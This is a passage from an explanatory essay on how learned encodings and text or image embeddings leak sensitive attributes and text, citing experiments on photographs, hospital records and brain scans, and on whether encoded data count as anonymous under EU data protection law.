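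Nobody would mind revealing this s. The theorem rules out protecting every conceivable attribute at once, but it doesn't show that a harmful one must leak. The encoder in the example sends only a yes-or-no prediction, the least any useful service could receive. It counts as leaking because its output is compared with the true label, and even the best prediction is sometimes wrong. The number of possible outputs limits the damage, since a z with two values can at most double an attacker's accuracy in guessing any attribute.

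If x determines y, the objection no longer applies, because the encoder can output y and leak nothing beyond what y reveals. Stadler and colleagues argue that their assumption is realistic for noisy or subjective labels such as "smiling" or "attractive".

They also prove that local differential privacy implies least privilege at the same level, and conclude that least privilege can't be an alternative that sacrifices less utility. The proof gives both the same upper bound on utility, but one may come closer to it than the other. In the example, the encoder that outputs x has a level of 1 and a utility of 0.85. An encoder that satisfies local differential privacy at that level (r = 2) would have to flip x a third of the time, which leaves a utility of only 0.34. Least privilege limits an average over the population rather than the worst case, so it can preserve more utility but protects less.

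In their experiments, Stadler and colleagues looked for leakage of more ordinary attributes. They took 12 labels from the 13,143 LFWA+ photographs, used each in turn as the task, and attacked the last layer of the trained network. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's utility. A network trained to recognise smiling helped the attacker infer whether a person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

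For each task, they then retrained the network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, which they compare to whack-a-mole. On the Adult data, where the encoder was trained with MaxEnt-ARL to predict income, the gain exceeded the utility for two of the four attributes they tested (age, education, race and sex). They found the same pattern in a sample of 5.2 million Texas hospital records.

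### When the threat is known

The theorem doesn't rule out hiding a particular attribute, and Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes possible. A designer worried about one inference, such as an insurer working out a customer's ethnicity, doesn't need to protect every attribute. The designer can also choose to hide several. When Zheng and Li hid gender and race together in the photographs, the basic attack reached 62.7% and 49.7%, only slightly more than when they hid each alone.

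The designer must also know which vector will leave the system. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, fine-tuned a language model to summarise hospital stays while hiding the patient's recorded race, using an adversary attached to the model's vector for the last token of the input. With five equally common groups, guessing is right 20% of the time. A linear attacker reached 20.3% accuracy on the protected vector and a neural one 20.6%, compared with 23.0% and 21.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But many systems instead store the average of the vectors for all tokens, and the linear attacker still reached about 32% on that unprotected average. When the researchers trained the model to protect the average, the lowest attacker accuracy on validation data was 30.8%.

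The protected vector was safe only if training stopped at the right point. After 800 more steps, the attackers' accuracy on it rose again to about 23%. A classifier could also identify the recorded race from the generated summaries 29.9% of the time. It did about as well on summaries written by people, so the cues are part of the medical content.

### What current embeddings reveal

Many companies store embeddings of texts or images in databases for search. Most of these embeddings come from models trained without any attempt to hide an attribute. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested embeddings of brain scans from five models, none of them trained to recognise sex. A classifier identified the patient's sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, depending on the model and the dataset. The models whose embeddings made it easiest to link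 two scans of the same person were not always those that revealed most about sex, so a single privacy score would be misleading.

Testing with weak attackers can also make a representation seem more private than it is. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all the embeddings revealed sex and age. In many cases, simple classifiers could barely predict race from them, but a small neural network still could.

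With text, an attacker may recover the words themselves. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from the embeddings of three models. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's model. The health prompts were questions and instructions, often with repetitive wording, not medical notes. The study didn't measure how often the reconstructions preserved names or numbers, and longer texts may be harder to recover.

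According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), recent methods of reconstructing text from embeddings need few or no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, while earlier methods needed more. All the attacks the paper reviews still need either such pairs or access to the embedding model, so restricting both makes reconstruction harder.

### Whether encoded data are anonymous under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to data about identified or identifiable people, not to anonymous data. A limit on leakage doesn't determine whether z is personal or anonymous. If each z is linked to a customer number, it is personal data even when the encoder hides gender perfectly. An encoding that reveals gender may be anonymous if nobody can identify the person it describes.

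The leading case concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from its former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, that such data are not always personal data for everyone. If the pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses identical definitions, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

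The rules may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EU's data protection authorities have drafted guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026. According to Chatzitheodorou in *It's all 'relative'*, the draft also allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use.

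Whether encoded data is personal data therefore depends on who holds z. A company that keeps the original records and the encoder can usually encode the records again and look for a match, so for that company z is very likely personal data. For a vendor that has only z, this is less likely, unless the vendor can reconstruct a text that contains a name or link z to a database it already owns. The results on text embeddings make it risky to call such vectors anonymous without testing them first.

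Even if z is anonymous for the vendor, the company that collected the records still has duties. In EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice judged the duty to inform people from the point of view of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board therefore had to tell people that their comments might go to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The same reasoning suggests that a company should tell customers, when it collects their data, if it plans to send encoded records to a vendor.
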